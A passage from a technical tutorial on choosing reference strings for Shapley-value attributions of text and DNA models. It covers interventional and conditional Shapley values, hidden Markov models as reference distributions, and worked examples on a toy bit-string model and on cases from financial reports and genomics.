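All of these hold because the credit is an average with positive weights. The running example illustrates the first one in reverse. Turning a 0 into a 1 can create a 11 but never destroy one, so an input 0 that replaces a reference 1 can never get positive credit. For example, position 3 gets −16/96 with the reference 001 and −48/96 with 011.

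A larger effect when a phrase is added to the reference also does not guarantee a larger credit. With two phrases, each credit is the average of the phrase's effect when added to the reference and its effect when added with the other phrase already present. So even if "gross margin" in a model of Tesla has a larger effect than "earnings" in a model of Amazon when each is added to the reference, its credit may be smaller, because that comparison leaves out the second effect.

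The conditions are less useful in practice than they look, because "in every context" is hard to satisfy. Replacing "strong" with "stable" in the sentence about earnings lowers the credit from 0.95 to 0.57. This agrees with the theorem, but does not show that FinBERT scores every sentence higher with "strong" than with "stable". Chen and Guo also write that a section of a company report describing risks is guaranteed a non-negative credit for risk, but this holds only if adding the section never lowers the model's score.

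A neutral-looking text also doesn't always get a neutral score. Chen and Guo replace "stable earnings" with "financial statement" in matching sentences about Amazon and Coca-Cola. FinBERT scores the original sentences 0.61 and 0.91. The credits add up to 0.74 for Amazon and 1.13 for Coca-Cola, so by efficiency the references must score about −0.13 and −0.22. The credit totals differ by 0.39 but the original scores differ by only 0.30, so about 0.09 of the gap between the companies' totals comes from the references.

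### An empty report and last year's report

The choice of reference string is cleaner for longer documents. Chen and Guo had GPT-5.2 rate the risk sections of companies' annual reports from 0 (no risk) to 10, with the text under each risk heading as one player. They repeated the calculation 30 times and averaged the credits.

For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the reference was an empty text and the score was 10.0. Credit risks received 4.04 of this, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors 0.22. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Chen and Guo consider the attribution a success because market and liquidity risks received a large share. This evidence is rather weak. Credit risks received more, although they played a smaller part in the collapse. GPT-5.2 is also newer than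 the collapse, so its training data may have covered it. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, so the score does not distinguish the two banks.

For the shoe company Crocs, the input was the 2021 report and the reference was the 2020 report. GPT-5.2 now rated the change in risk, at 5.33. Financial and accounting risks received 2.80, risks specific to the company and its strategy 1.84, and economic risks −0.70. This fits the company's history, since Crocs took on substantial debt to buy another shoe brand, HEYDUDE, while the risks from the pandemic eased. With an empty reference, the section on the economy would presumably have received positive credit, because it still described serious risks. Someone deciding whether to lend to Crocs at all might prefer the empty text, and someone who already lent to it in 2020 might prefer last year's report. (The two sets of credits differ in more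 than the reference, because Chen and Guo also changed the prompt.)

Headings make it easy to match one report with another, but matching token by token is harder because two texts rarely have the same length. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a measure of how uncertain a language model is about medical exam questions, and uses other exam questions as references. It gives each reference the same number of positions as the input and keeps the input's attention mask and position information. These changes can alter the model's output on the reference, so the method checks how far that output differs from the output on the same question in its original format. Baseline Shapley values need the same check because, by efficiency, they sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the prepared reference.

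### Shuffled copies of the input

DNA has no obvious neutral letter, and even a stretch of a thousand A's is a highly unusual sequence. Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results by filling each position with the average frequencies of the four letters in background DNA, and also by shuffling the input several times and averaging the resulting credits.

Instead of shuffling single letters, most later work uses dinucleotide shuffles, which rearrange a sequence so that every pair of neighbouring letters occurs exactly as often as before. For example, GATTACA can become GACATTA. Both contain GA, AT, TT, TA, AC and CA once each, but only the original contains the longer pattern TTAC. *UniChrom*, which predicts contacts between distant parts of the genome, gives the usual reason, which is that shuffling preserves the proportion of G and C and the frequencies of pairs but disrupts motifs,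 the short patterns that proteins recognise. The credits should then reflect motifs rather than the general make-up of the sequence.

That is an advantage only if the sequence's overall composition is not of interest. If a model returns a high output because a sequence is rich in G and C, its shuffled copies will score high too, and the credits will add up to nearly 0. In the extreme case of the model that detects 11, the credits always add up to 0, because shuffling preserves the pairs and a shuffled copy therefore contains 11 exactly when the original does. For example, the only dinucleotide shuffle of 110 is 110 itself. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* instead shuffles 100 randomly chosen regulatory sequences and uses these copies as references for every input. An input that is unusually rich in G and C then differs from its references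 in this respect too, so the credits can reflect it.

A single shuffled copy is also a poor reference because, if the four letters are equally common, it will match the input at about a quarter of the positions by chance, and those positions get zero credit. Studies therefore average over several copies, for example 20 in *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*. These copies form a small reference distribution.

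A reference that matches the input at some positions can also be useful. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, some stretches of the input consist only of N's. Each reference has the same stretches, and only the DNA between them is shuffled, so the N's get zero credit.

Using different references can also make attribution methods harder to compare. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses ten shuffled copies as references for a method based on DeepLIFT but an all-zero reference for integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each letter along a path from the reference to the input. If the two methods disagree about a letter, the difference in references may be the cause.

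### A reference at the decision threshold

Izzo and colleagues propose a reference on which the model returns the threshold that people use to make decisions. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted probability of default exceeds 0.5, the model should return exactly 0.5 on the reference, because that prediction gives the bank no reason to decide either way. The credits then add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the threshold, which is often what an applicant wants to know.

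Many inputs can produce a prediction of 0.5, so Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice. For a model that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum of numerical features, they pick a single percentile p. Each feature with a positive weight takes its p-th percentile in the data, and each feature with a negative weight takes its (100 − p)-th. As p goes from 0 to 100, the model's output rises from its lowest value to its highest, so if it rises without jumps, some p must give exactly 0.5. For networks with several layers, they apply the procedure backwards from the output, which produces many references and takes exponentially longer as layers are added.

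They tested the idea on 100 artificial data sets and on data on credit card defaults. As they replaced more and more features, only their reference moved the model's log-odds steadily towards zero on every data set. The log-odds were bound to end near zero, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so only the steadiness is informative. In a separate test, they replaced the features with the highest attributions by their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it performed. Their reference did best on the credit card data, but drawing references from the data did best on the artificial data sets.

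None of this carries over directly to strings. Letters and words have no percentiles, and Izzo and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. One can still search a list of candidate strings for one that scores close to the threshold, but there may not be one, as with the model that detects 11, which returns only 0 or 1.

A neutral output also does not guarantee neutral symbols. Suppose a model counts the a's in a string and subtracts the number of b's. The input ac scores 1, while cc and ab both score 0. With the reference cc, the a gets a credit of 1 and the c gets 0. With ab, the a gets 0 because the reference has an a there too, and the c gets 1 because it replaces a b. Both references have a neutral output, but only cc consists of symbols that do not affect the score. It is better to look for neutral symbols first and use the output as a check.

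### A procedure for picking a reference

1. Write down the question in the form "why this output rather than the output for ...?" and complete it with an actual string, such as last year's report or the same medical note with a normal blood pressure. If several strings would do equally well, average over them instead.
2. Match the reference to the input unit by unit. An adjective should replace an adjective, or nothing at all, and every unit that the question is about should differ between the two strings.
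3. Run the model on the reference alone and report the output next to the credits. The output should make sense to someone who knows the subject. A bland sentence with a strongly negative score, or a row of masks that the model confidently assigns to one class, is a reason to try something else.
4. Read some of the hybrid strings, especially those that keep or replace just one or two units, because each of these carries the most weight. If they are ungrammatical, or contain important patterns that straddle kept and replaced symbols, a language model that fills the gaps to fit the remaining text may do better than any fixed reference.
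5. Settle on the reference before looking at the credits, and repeat the calculation with at least one other string that answers the same question.

Some bad references can be spotted only after computing the credits. Large positive and negative credits that nearly cancel, as with the reference 011, show that the model reached similar outputs on the input and the reference for different reasons. This can be interesting, but it rarely explains why the output is high. If almost every credit is zero, the reference is probably too similar to the input. If a unit's credit changes sign when one meaningless token replaces another, such as padding instead of end-of-text, the credit reflects the placeholder more than the unit.

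## Averaging over references drawn from a hidden Markov model

If several reference strings answer a question equally well, an analyst can average over them. A probability distribution over strings extends this to every possible reference by giving each one a weight. Let z be a random string of the same length as the input x, drawn from a distribution D. The value of a coalition S is the expected output on the hybrid string:

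v(S) = E_{z∼D} [ f(x_S; z_{N∖S}) ]

To sample from this, draw all of z without looking at x, and then write the input's symbols over it at the positions in S. The kept symbols have no influence on the replacements. (Choosing replacements that fit the kept symbols leads to the conditional Shapley value, which can be very different.)

Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley value of this game Random Baseline Shapley, Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal", and many others say "interventional". The term "interventional" comes from causal inference, but Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention here changes the model's inputs, not the things in the world that those inputs describe. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses the same name for a causal version, in which the replacements depend on the causal effects of the kept features. Two papers that report "interventional" credits may therefore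 use different formulas.

### The averaging identity

Write v_z for the game in which z is the only reference, so that v_z(S) = f(x_S; z_{N∖S}). The expectation is a weighted sum over strings:

v(S) = Σ_z P(z) · v_z(S)

The weight P(z) is the same for every coalition, so the game v is a weighted sum of the games v_z. Linearity then gives

φᵢ(v) = Σ_z P(z) · φᵢ(v_z)

The interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values over references drawn from D. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves this and uses it to show that several existing methods differ only in how they weight the references. The proof would fail if the probability of z changed with S, as it does when the replacements depend on the kept symbols.

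For the input 110 and the model that looks for 11, there are only eight possible references.

| Reference | Output on the reference | Credits over 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 48, 48, 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 32, 80, −16 |
| 010 | 0 | 96, 0, 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 48, 0, −48 |
| 100 | 0 | 0, 96, 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0, 96, 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

If each bit of z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, every reference has weight 1/8. The average attributions to the three positions are then 28/96, 40/96 and −8/96, which add up to 60/96, or 5/8. This agrees with efficiency, because three of the eight references contain 11 and 1 − 3/8 = 5/8.

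### What the average rewards and hides

A reference z that matches the input x at position i gives that position zero credit, so the position's interventional credit is the probability that z differs from x there, multiplied by the average credit over the references that differ. For position 1 of the input 110, this is 1/2 × 56/96 = 28/96. The zeros from matching references therefore shrink the average credit of symbols that the distribution often produces.

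The discount can be large. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model for a moving company that recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. For an applicant who is both, with references drawn from the data, being male gets a credit of 0.05 and lifting 0.45, although the model treats the two features identically. With references drawn uniformly, each gets 0.375. Merrick and Taly regard the unequal credits as an artifact of the data. In one sense they are, but they are also reasonable as a comparison with the other applicants. Most of the others are male too, so being male explains little of why this applicant scores higher than they do. The small credit does not mean that the model hardly uses the feature.

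An average can also hide large credits that cancel. One of Merrick and Taly's models predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day gets an average credit of 3, compared with 47 for the temperature. Yet with more than 60% of the references, the hour has the largest credit of the five features in absolute size. Some references come from busier hours and others from quieter ones, so the hour's positive and negative credits nearly cancel. A symbol's credits cannot cancel this way in 110, because no reference gives a 1 negative credit or the 0 positive credit. But they still vary. The first symbol's credit of 28/96 is the average of four zeros and 32/96, 48/96, 48/96 and 96/96. It is worth checking this spread before reporting the average.

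Merrick and Taly suggest grouping references that produce similar credits and reporting each group's average. Their example explains a well-educated person's low score from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. More than half of the references fell into a group that scored about as low as this person and produced almost no credit. In a group with 2% of the references, which scored 0.67 on average, education's average credit was −0.47, compared with −0.01 over all references.

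A position that the model ignores still gets zero credit after averaging, whatever the distribution.

### Hidden Markov models

Uniform references are easy to define but can be very unlike real inputs. In the income model, drawing each feature uniformly from its range gives almost every reference a capital gain, although more than 90% of the people in the data had none. Capital gain then receives a credit of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when references come from the data. The problem would be worse for text, since tokens drawn uniformly from a language model's vocabulary form gibberish.

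A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a small random generator that can imitate real strings more closely. It moves between states that nobody observes and emits one symbol from each state it visits. Three objects define it:

- a start vector π, which holds the probability of starting in each state;
- a transition matrix T, where T_{jk} is the probability of moving from state j to state k;
- an emission matrix O, where O_{jσ} is the probability of emitting the symbol σ from state j.

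The entries of π add up to 1, and so does every row of T and O. The next state depends only on the current state, and each symbol depends only on the state that emits it.

*Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of a diary that lists how many ice creams someone ate each day, from one to three. The hidden states are hot and cold days. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. The next day is hot with probability 0.6 after a hot day and 0.5 after a cold day. On hot days the probabilities of one, two and three ice creams are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and on cold days they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

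The forward algorithm computes the probability of the diary 3, 1, 3 without adding up the probabilities for all eight possible weather sequences, a method that becomes impractical for long strings. For each state, it tracks the probability of having produced the symbols so far and being in that state now. After the first 3, these probabilities are 0.32 for hot and 0.02 for cold. After the 1, they are 0.0404 and 0.069, and after the second 3, they are about 0.0235 and 0.0051. The sum of the final two, about 0.0286, is the probability of the diary. With K states and n symbols, the algorithm takes about K²n steps instead of summing over Kⁿ sequences.

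The same calculation is a matrix product. For each symbol σ, put the probabilities of emitting σ on the diagonal of a matrix diag(O_σ), and let M_σ = diag(O_σ) T. Then

P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = π M_{w₁} M_{w₂} ⋯ M_{wₙ} 1

where π is a row and 1 is a column of ones. (The last T has no effect, because its rows sum to 1.) An HMM is therefore a weighted automaton whose output is a probability.

*A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) uses a transition matrix whose columns sum to 1, so the start vector goes on the right and the matrices run from the last symbol back to the first. Marzouk and colleagues cite that formula but define T so that its rows sum to 1, and they write the matrices in forward order. Code that follows their version literally will give wrong numbers. In the ice-cream model, for example, the probabilities of the three possible counts on the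 first day would add up to 1.06.

### Simpler references as special cases

An HMM can reproduce most of the references already in use. Marzouk and colleagues give the constructions, mainly because an algorithm that works for every HMM then works for all of these references.

A hidden Markov model needs only one state to generate independent symbols with the same frequencies at every position. A Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, needs one state per symbol of the alphabet, and each state always emits its own symbol. If each symbol depends on the previous k symbols, the model needs one state for each string of k symbols, so DNA needs 4 states for k = 1 and 1,024 for k = 5.

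An HMM can generate a single reference string of length n using n states in a row. It starts in the first state, emits the first symbol of the reference, moves to the second state, and so on. Baseline Shapley values are therefore interventional Shapley values for an HMM with no randomness in its first n symbols.

An HMM can represent a finite dataset of equally long strings with one state per string, if the emission probabilities may depend on the position. It picks a state at the start, stays there, and emits that state's string one symbol per position. An ordinary HMM can do the same by using pairs of a state and a position as its states, which multiplies the number of states by roughly n. Marzouk and colleagues also describe a construction that merges strings with a common beginning. It has one state for every prefix in the dataset, and its transition probabilities match how often each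 prefix is followed by the next in the stored strings. For the dataset 000, 001, 011 and 111, the HMM starts at the prefix 0 with probability 3/4, moves to 00 with probability 2/3, and then to 001 with probability 1/2. The product is 1/4, the frequency of 001 in the dataset. With this dataset as the reference, the credits for 110 are 32/96, 32/96 and −16/96, the averages of the four rows in the table.

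The dinucleotide shuffle gives every position of 110 zero credit. A Markov chain fitted to the pairs in 110 is a looser version of the shuffle. It preserves pair frequencies only on average, so some of its strings lack the 11 and the credits need not be zero. The chain starts with a 1, and after a 1 it emits 1 or 0 with equal probability. Half of its strings begin with 11, and with these as references no position gets credit. The other half begin with 10, and with these the middle symbol gets credit for the whole output. The average credits are 0, 48/96 and 0.

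### Two hidden states and the input 110

Now let an HMM have two states, A and B, and start in either with equal probability. It never switches. State A emits 1 with probability 3/4 and state B with probability 1/4. Its strings are therefore mostly 1s or mostly 0s, much as some stretches of DNA are rich in G and C and others are poor in them. The matrix M₁ has 3/4 and 1/4 on its diagonal, M₀ has 1/4 and 3/4, and both are zero elsewhere. The probability of 110 is

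1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/32

The strings 000 and 111 each have probability 7/32, and each of the other six has 3/32.

The table gives the coalition values for uniform bits and for this HMM.

| Coalition S | Pattern | v(S), uniform bits | v(S), HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ### | 12/32 | 13/32 |
| {1} | 1## | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| {2} | #1# | 24/32 | 22/32 |
| {3} | ##0 | 8/32 | 10/32 |
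| {1,2} | 11# | 32/32 | 32/32 |
| {1,3} | 1#0 | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| {2,3} | #10 | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| {1,2,3} | 110 | 32/32 | 32/32 |

For #1#, the hybrid string contains 11 unless both replacements are 0. The probability that it contains 11 is 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16 in state A and 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16 in state B, and the average is 11/16, or 22/32.

Position 1 raises the value by 3/32 when it joins the empty coalition, by 10/32 when it joins {2}, by 6/32 when it joins {3}, and by 16/32 when it joins {2,3}. With the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, its credit is

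3/96 + 5/96 + 3/96 + 16/96 = 27/96

The same calculation gives 36/96 for position 2 and −6/96 for position 3. The credits add up to 57/96 = 19/32, which equals 1 − 13/32, as efficiency requires. Averaging the eight baseline results with weights 7/32 and 3/32 gives the same credits. For example, the credit for position 2, in units of 1/96, is (7 × 48 + 3 × (80 + 96 + 96))/32 = 36.

Under both distributions, each position holds a 1 half of the time. The credits differ only because the HMM's symbols tend to be equal. This makes two neighbouring 1s more likely, which raises the value of ##0, but it makes at least one 1 among two symbols less likely, which lowers the value of #1#. The patterns with one replaced position have the same value under both distributions, because they depend only on how often that position holds a 1. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with a model that multiplies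 two bits. If the reference is 00 or 11 with equal probability, the average output is 1/2, so the credits for the input 11 must add up to 1/2. If the two bits are independent and each is 1 half of the time, the average output is 1/4, so the credits must add up to 3/4.

With references from state A alone, the credits for 110 are 13.5/96, 22.5/96 and −7.5/96. With references from state B alone, they are 40.5/96, 49.5/96 and −4.5/96. The HMM's credits are the averages of the two. The 1s in the input get more credit when the reference strings have few 1s. If an analyst knows that the relevant comparison is with strings rich in 1s, state A alone is the better reference, because the average over both states also includes comparisons with strings in which 1s are rare.

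### Fitting the model to data

In practice an analyst has a collection of strings and must estimate π, T and O from them. The standard method is the Baum–Welch algorithm. If we knew the state behind every symbol, we could simply count how often each transition and each emission occurs. Since we don't, the algorithm counts each possibility in proportion to its probability under the current estimates. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland give the steps:

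1. Choose starting values for the probabilities.
2. For each training string, run the forward algorithm and a matching backward algorithm, which works from the end of the string. Together they give the probability of each transition and each state at every position.
3. Add these probabilities up over all positions and strings to get expected counts. The counts can begin at small positive numbers, called pseudocounts, so that an event missing from the data does not get probability zero.
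4. Divide the counts by their totals to get new probabilities, and compute the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the HMM assigns to the training strings.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the log-likelihood barely changes.

Hsu and colleagues point out that such methods can get stuck at a local optimum and need careful starting values. In the two-state example, if A and B start with the same emission probabilities, the algorithm splits every expected count evenly between them, and their emission probabilities stay equal however many rounds it runs. Because half of the symbols in the data are 1s, the algorithm settles on uniform bits, and 110 gets the credits 28, 40 and −8 instead of 27, 36 and −6. Starting from several random points and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood is a precaution that takes little extra computation.

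Hsu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no starting values. Their method records how often each symbol, pair and triple occurs at the beginning of the training strings, then uses a singular value decomposition to convert these frequencies into one matrix per symbol. Products of the matrices approximate the string probabilities. They prove that the method works with enough data if the states are sufficiently distinct, which rules out, for instance, a state whose emission probabilities are a mixture of those of other states. The result is a weighted automaton but not quite an HMM, because it has no explicit transition or emission probabilities and, with limited data, can assign some strings a slightly negative probability. Negative probabilities make sampling references awkward, but they are not a problem for exact calculations that only multiply matrices.

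The analyst also has to choose the number of states. More states always allow a fit at least as good to the training strings, so the usual criteria subtract a penalty for complexity. *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024) gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) as

BIC = 2ℓ − ρ log N

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, ρ the number of free parameters and N the number of observations. The best model is the one with the highest BIC. For binary strings, one state has one free parameter and two states have five. With strings of length 3 from the two-state example, it takes roughly a hundred of them before the better fit outweighs the penalty and BIC favours two states.

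Both that paper and *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) find that BIC tends to choose too many states on real data. According to the 2017 paper, this happens because additional states absorb some of the structure in the data that the HMM leaves out, and those states no longer have a clear meaning. The paper is written for researchers who track animals and want each state to stand for a behaviour such as resting or foraging, so it recommends combining the criteria with expert judgement.

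A state without a clear meaning seems less of a problem for attribution. The credits depend only on the probabilities of the strings, so such a state does no harm if it makes those probabilities more accurate. The problem to check for is the HMM memorising its training strings, and a better test for this is the log-likelihood of strings that the analyst kept out of the fitting. It also helps to compute the credits with, say, 5, 10 and 20 states, and to stop adding states once neither the held-out likelihood nor the credits change much.

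### How misfit changes the credits

An HMM is good at local dependence, such as which letters tend to follow which, and at slow changes in composition. It is poor at long-range structure. If it keeps switching between its states, the influence of one symbol on another usually fades exponentially with distance. The number of steps it spends in a state also follows a fixed pattern, in which a stay of one step is always the most likely and longer stays become steadily rarer. Real segments, such as genes or the paragraphs of a report, often have a typical length instead. (Hidden semi-Markov models remove this second restriction by giving each state its own distribution of durations.)

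The averaging identity limits how much error a poor fit can cause in a position's credit. Let δ be the total variation distance between the true and fitted distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of strings. The credit can then be off by at most δ times the gap between the position's highest and lowest baseline credits. Between uniform bits and the two-state HMM, δ is 3/16, since 000 and 111 together have probability 8/32 under uniform bits and 14/32 under the HMM. The baseline credits for the middle symbol of 110 range from 0 to 1, so the limit is 3/16, or 18/96. The actual difference is 4/96.

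For long strings this limit is often useless, because small errors accumulate and δ approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues' guarantee also weakens, because their error in total variation grows with the length of the string. But the credits may still be accurate. Suppose a DNA model adds up scores for every window of eight neighbouring letters. By linearity, the credits for the whole model are the sums of the credits for the windows, and each window involves only eight letters of the reference. An HMM that gets the probabilities of all eight-letter windows right will give exactly the right credits, however badly it models the dependence between letters further apart.

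An HMM's failure to capture long-range structure matters more when the model being explained uses that structure. Suppose that in real strings of bits, the last symbol always equals the first, as a closing bracket matches an opening one, and that 0 and 1 are equally likely. The model returns 1 if the two symbols agree and 0 otherwise. For an input that starts and ends with 1, references drawn from real strings have an average output of 1, the same as the input's, so there is no difference to divide and both symbols get zero credit. If the HMM's state at the end of the string carries no information about the first symbol, its references have matching ends only half of the time. The average output is then 1/2, and each of the two symbols gets a credit of 1/4. These nonzero credits come from comparing the input with strings that never occur, though they may look more informative because the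 model does depend on both symbols.

An HMM could store a string's first symbol for as long as necessary if it had two copies of every state, one for strings that began with 0 and one for strings that began with 1. But each further bit it stores doubles the number of states again, so an HMM can't keep track of who said what in a long text.

A simple check is to compare the model's average output on a few hundred strings from the HMM with its average on held-out real strings. If the averages differ, the sum of the credits will be off by that difference, and the model is responding to something in the real strings that the HMM fails to reproduce. Equal averages do not guarantee correct credits for individual positions.

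### Using a dataset or a neural generator instead

For many purposes, real strings are better references than strings sampled from an HMM, because they contain all the long-range structure that an HMM misses. Chen and colleagues note that analysts usually take a moderate number of examples from the training or test data. Analysts can pick the examples at random if they use many, but if they use few, Chen and colleagues suggest clustering the data first so that the references cover it better.

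A dataset also makes it easy to narrow the question. Merrick and Taly explained why a lending model gave an applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applicants, the credit score, the income and the ratio of debt to income each got a credit of 0.00. Compared only with accepted applicants, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. An applicant who wants to know what separates him from those who got a loan should see the second set. (An HMM can serve the same purpose if the analyst fits it only to strings from the group of interest.)

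It is harder to draw references from a dataset of strings than from a table, because the strings must have the same length as the input and their positions should be comparable. DNA sequences cut to a fixed length around the start of a gene meet these requirements, but emails don't. An HMM can generate strings of any length, and it also smooths out chance gaps in a small sample. If none of fifty stored strings has a C at position 17, replacements from the dataset will never put one there, but an HMM could.

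The strongest argument for an HMM is that, when the model being explained is simple, the average over all reference strings can be computed exactly. Marzouk and colleagues show how to do this in polynomial time for weighted automata. There are 4¹⁰⁰ DNA strings of length 100, and a sample covers almost none of them. With a neural network, the analyst has to sample references anyway and accept some sampling error, so this advantage disappears.

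A neural generator, such as a language model, can produce far more realistic strings than an HMM. Chen and colleagues discuss such generators for conditional Shapley values, where the generator has to fill in the positions missing from every possible coalition and it is hard to tell whether it does so accurately. For interventional values, the generator only needs to produce a set of complete strings once. The analyst can then use this set like a larger dataset, for every coalition, every input of the same length and every model. The probability of a single string is usually easy to compute, but there is no efficient way to sum over all strings, so the averages remain estimates.

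The added realism has limited benefit. When a coalition is missing only one position, the result depends only on how often the generator puts each symbol there, and even a crude HMM can get these frequencies right. When many positions are missing, the replacements fit each other but do not depend on the kept symbols. For example, if the input is "The bank raised interest rates" and the reference is the natural sentence "The nurse took his pulse", a coalition that keeps the second and fourth words of the input produces "The bank took interest pulse".

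## Conditioning the replacements on the symbols that stay

"The bank took interest pulse" combines parts of two ordinary sentences, but nobody would write it. References drawn without regard to the kept symbols can produce such strings, however realistic each reference is on its own. The credits then depend partly on how the model responds to inputs unlike any in its training data. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show the same problem with images by combining some pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from other images, which gives highly unrealistic results.

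One remedy is to choose replacements that fit the symbols that stay. With "bank" and "interest" in place, the whole string might become "The bank pays interest monthly". Formally, the value of a coalition S is the model's expected output on a string z from the distribution D, given that z has the input's symbols at every position in S:

v(S) = E_{z∼D} [ f(z) | z_S = x_S ]

The value of a coalition is the model's average output over the strings that match the input at every kept position, weighted by their probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The Shapley value of this game is the conditional Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Conditional Expectations Shapley, and other papers use "observational" or "on-manifold" (the data manifold is the set of inputs that resemble real data). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with this value function but approximated it with replacements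 drawn independently of the kept symbols.

Keeping every symbol still gives f(x) and keeping none still gives the average output, so conditioning can change how the credit is divided among the positions but not its sum. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the conditional and interventional values are equal if the symbols at different positions are independent. For uniform bits, the credits for 110 therefore remain 28/96, 40/96 and −8/96.

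### Updating the hidden state

In the two-state HMM, the symbols depend on each other only through the hidden state. We therefore use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each state given the kept symbols, then average the model's output over replacements from the two states, weighted by these probabilities.

In the pattern 1##, the 1 that stays raises the probability of state A from 1/2 to 3/4, because A emits a 1 three times as often as state B. The string contains 11 exactly when its second symbol is also a 1, which has probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, or 20/32, compared with 16/32 without conditioning.

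| Pattern | Probability of state A | v(S), conditional | v(S), interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ### | 1/2 | 13/32 | 13/32 |
| 1## | 3/4 | 20/32 | 16/32 |
| #1# | 3/4 | 26/32 | 22/32 |
| ##0 | 1/4 | 6/32 | 10/32 |
| 11# | 9/10 | 32/32 | 32/32 |
| 1#0 | 1/2 | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| #10 | 1/2 | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| 110 | 3/4 | 32/32 | 32/32 |

Position 1 raises the conditional value by 7/32 when it joins the empty coalition, by 6/32 when it joins {2}, by 10/32 when it joins {3}, and by 16/32 when it joins {2,3}. With the usual Shapley weights, its credit is 31/96. Position 2 gets 40/96 and position 3 gets −14/96. Without conditioning, the three credits are 27/96, 36/96 and −6/96. Each 1 gains 4/96 because it is now evidence that the missing symbols are 1s, as well as half of a possible 11. The 0 loses 8/96 because it is evidence that the missing symbols are 0s.

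If the HMM can switch between states, the forward and backward algorithms can do the updating, provided they skip the emission probability at every # position. This is still practical only for short strings because of the number of coalitions. Exact shortcuts exist for Markov chains but not for HMMs in general.

### Credit for a symbol that the model ignores

Suppose the model reads a string of two symbols and returns the first. The input is 11, and the replacements come from the same HMM.

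| Pattern | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| ## | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1# | 1 | 1 |
| #1 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

The interventional credits are 1/2 and 0. With conditioning, the second symbol raises the value by 1/8 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its credit is 1/16. The first symbol gets the remaining 7/16. The second symbol receives credit, even though the model never reads it, because it helps to predict the first.

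This is consistent with the null-player property, which concerns the game v. Adding position 2 to the empty coalition changes its value, so position 2 is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people care about the corresponding property of the model f, which they call Dummy: a feature the model ignores should get no credit. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features have no effect on the prediction, yet all seven get nonzero conditional Shapley values.

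The effect can be large. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use two bits that are always equal. If the model returns the first bit and the input is 11, each bit gets a credit of 1/4. The dependence in the HMM is weaker, but a long enough string gives a similar result. Suppose the input is a long row of 1s and the model reads only the first. Conditioning on a few of the others makes state A almost certain and raises the expected output from 1/2 to nearly 3/4. The first symbol then gets a credit of about 1/4, and the others share another 1/4.

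Conditioning can also reverse the expected sign of a credit. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model 100x + y and a data set with three equally common inputs (x, y): (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The credit of y is about 16 for the input (1,0) and about −8 for (1,1), although raising y raises the output. In this data set, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so conditioning on y = 0 raises the expected output.

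Their claim that linearity also fails is less convincing, because they compare single-feature models with a model of both features, which changes the set of players. If both features are players throughout, the conditional credits of two models add up to the credits of their sum, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

### Coalitions that match few strings or none

The conditional value is undefined when the kept symbols have probability zero. Suppose state A emits only 1s and state B only 0s. The HMM then produces only 111 and 000, neither of which matches the pattern 1#0.

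We can let each state occasionally emit the other symbol, but the value then depends on how often each state does so. If both do so equally rarely, the value of 1#0 is 1/2. If stray 0s from A are far more common than stray 1s from B, A is the more likely source, so the value is close to 1. The pseudocounts used in fitting an HMM can therefore determine the value of such a coalition, even if they barely change the probabilities of ordinary strings.

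With a finite data set, the obvious estimate of v(S) is the average output over the stored inputs that match the kept symbols. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value of the input is unique in the data, this estimate gives every feature the same credit. Whichever feature is added first, only the input itself still matches, so that feature gets the entire difference between the input's output and the average output. Averaging over all orders then makes the credits equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting inputs with similar values as matches prevented it, but the credits then depended on how similar the values had to be.

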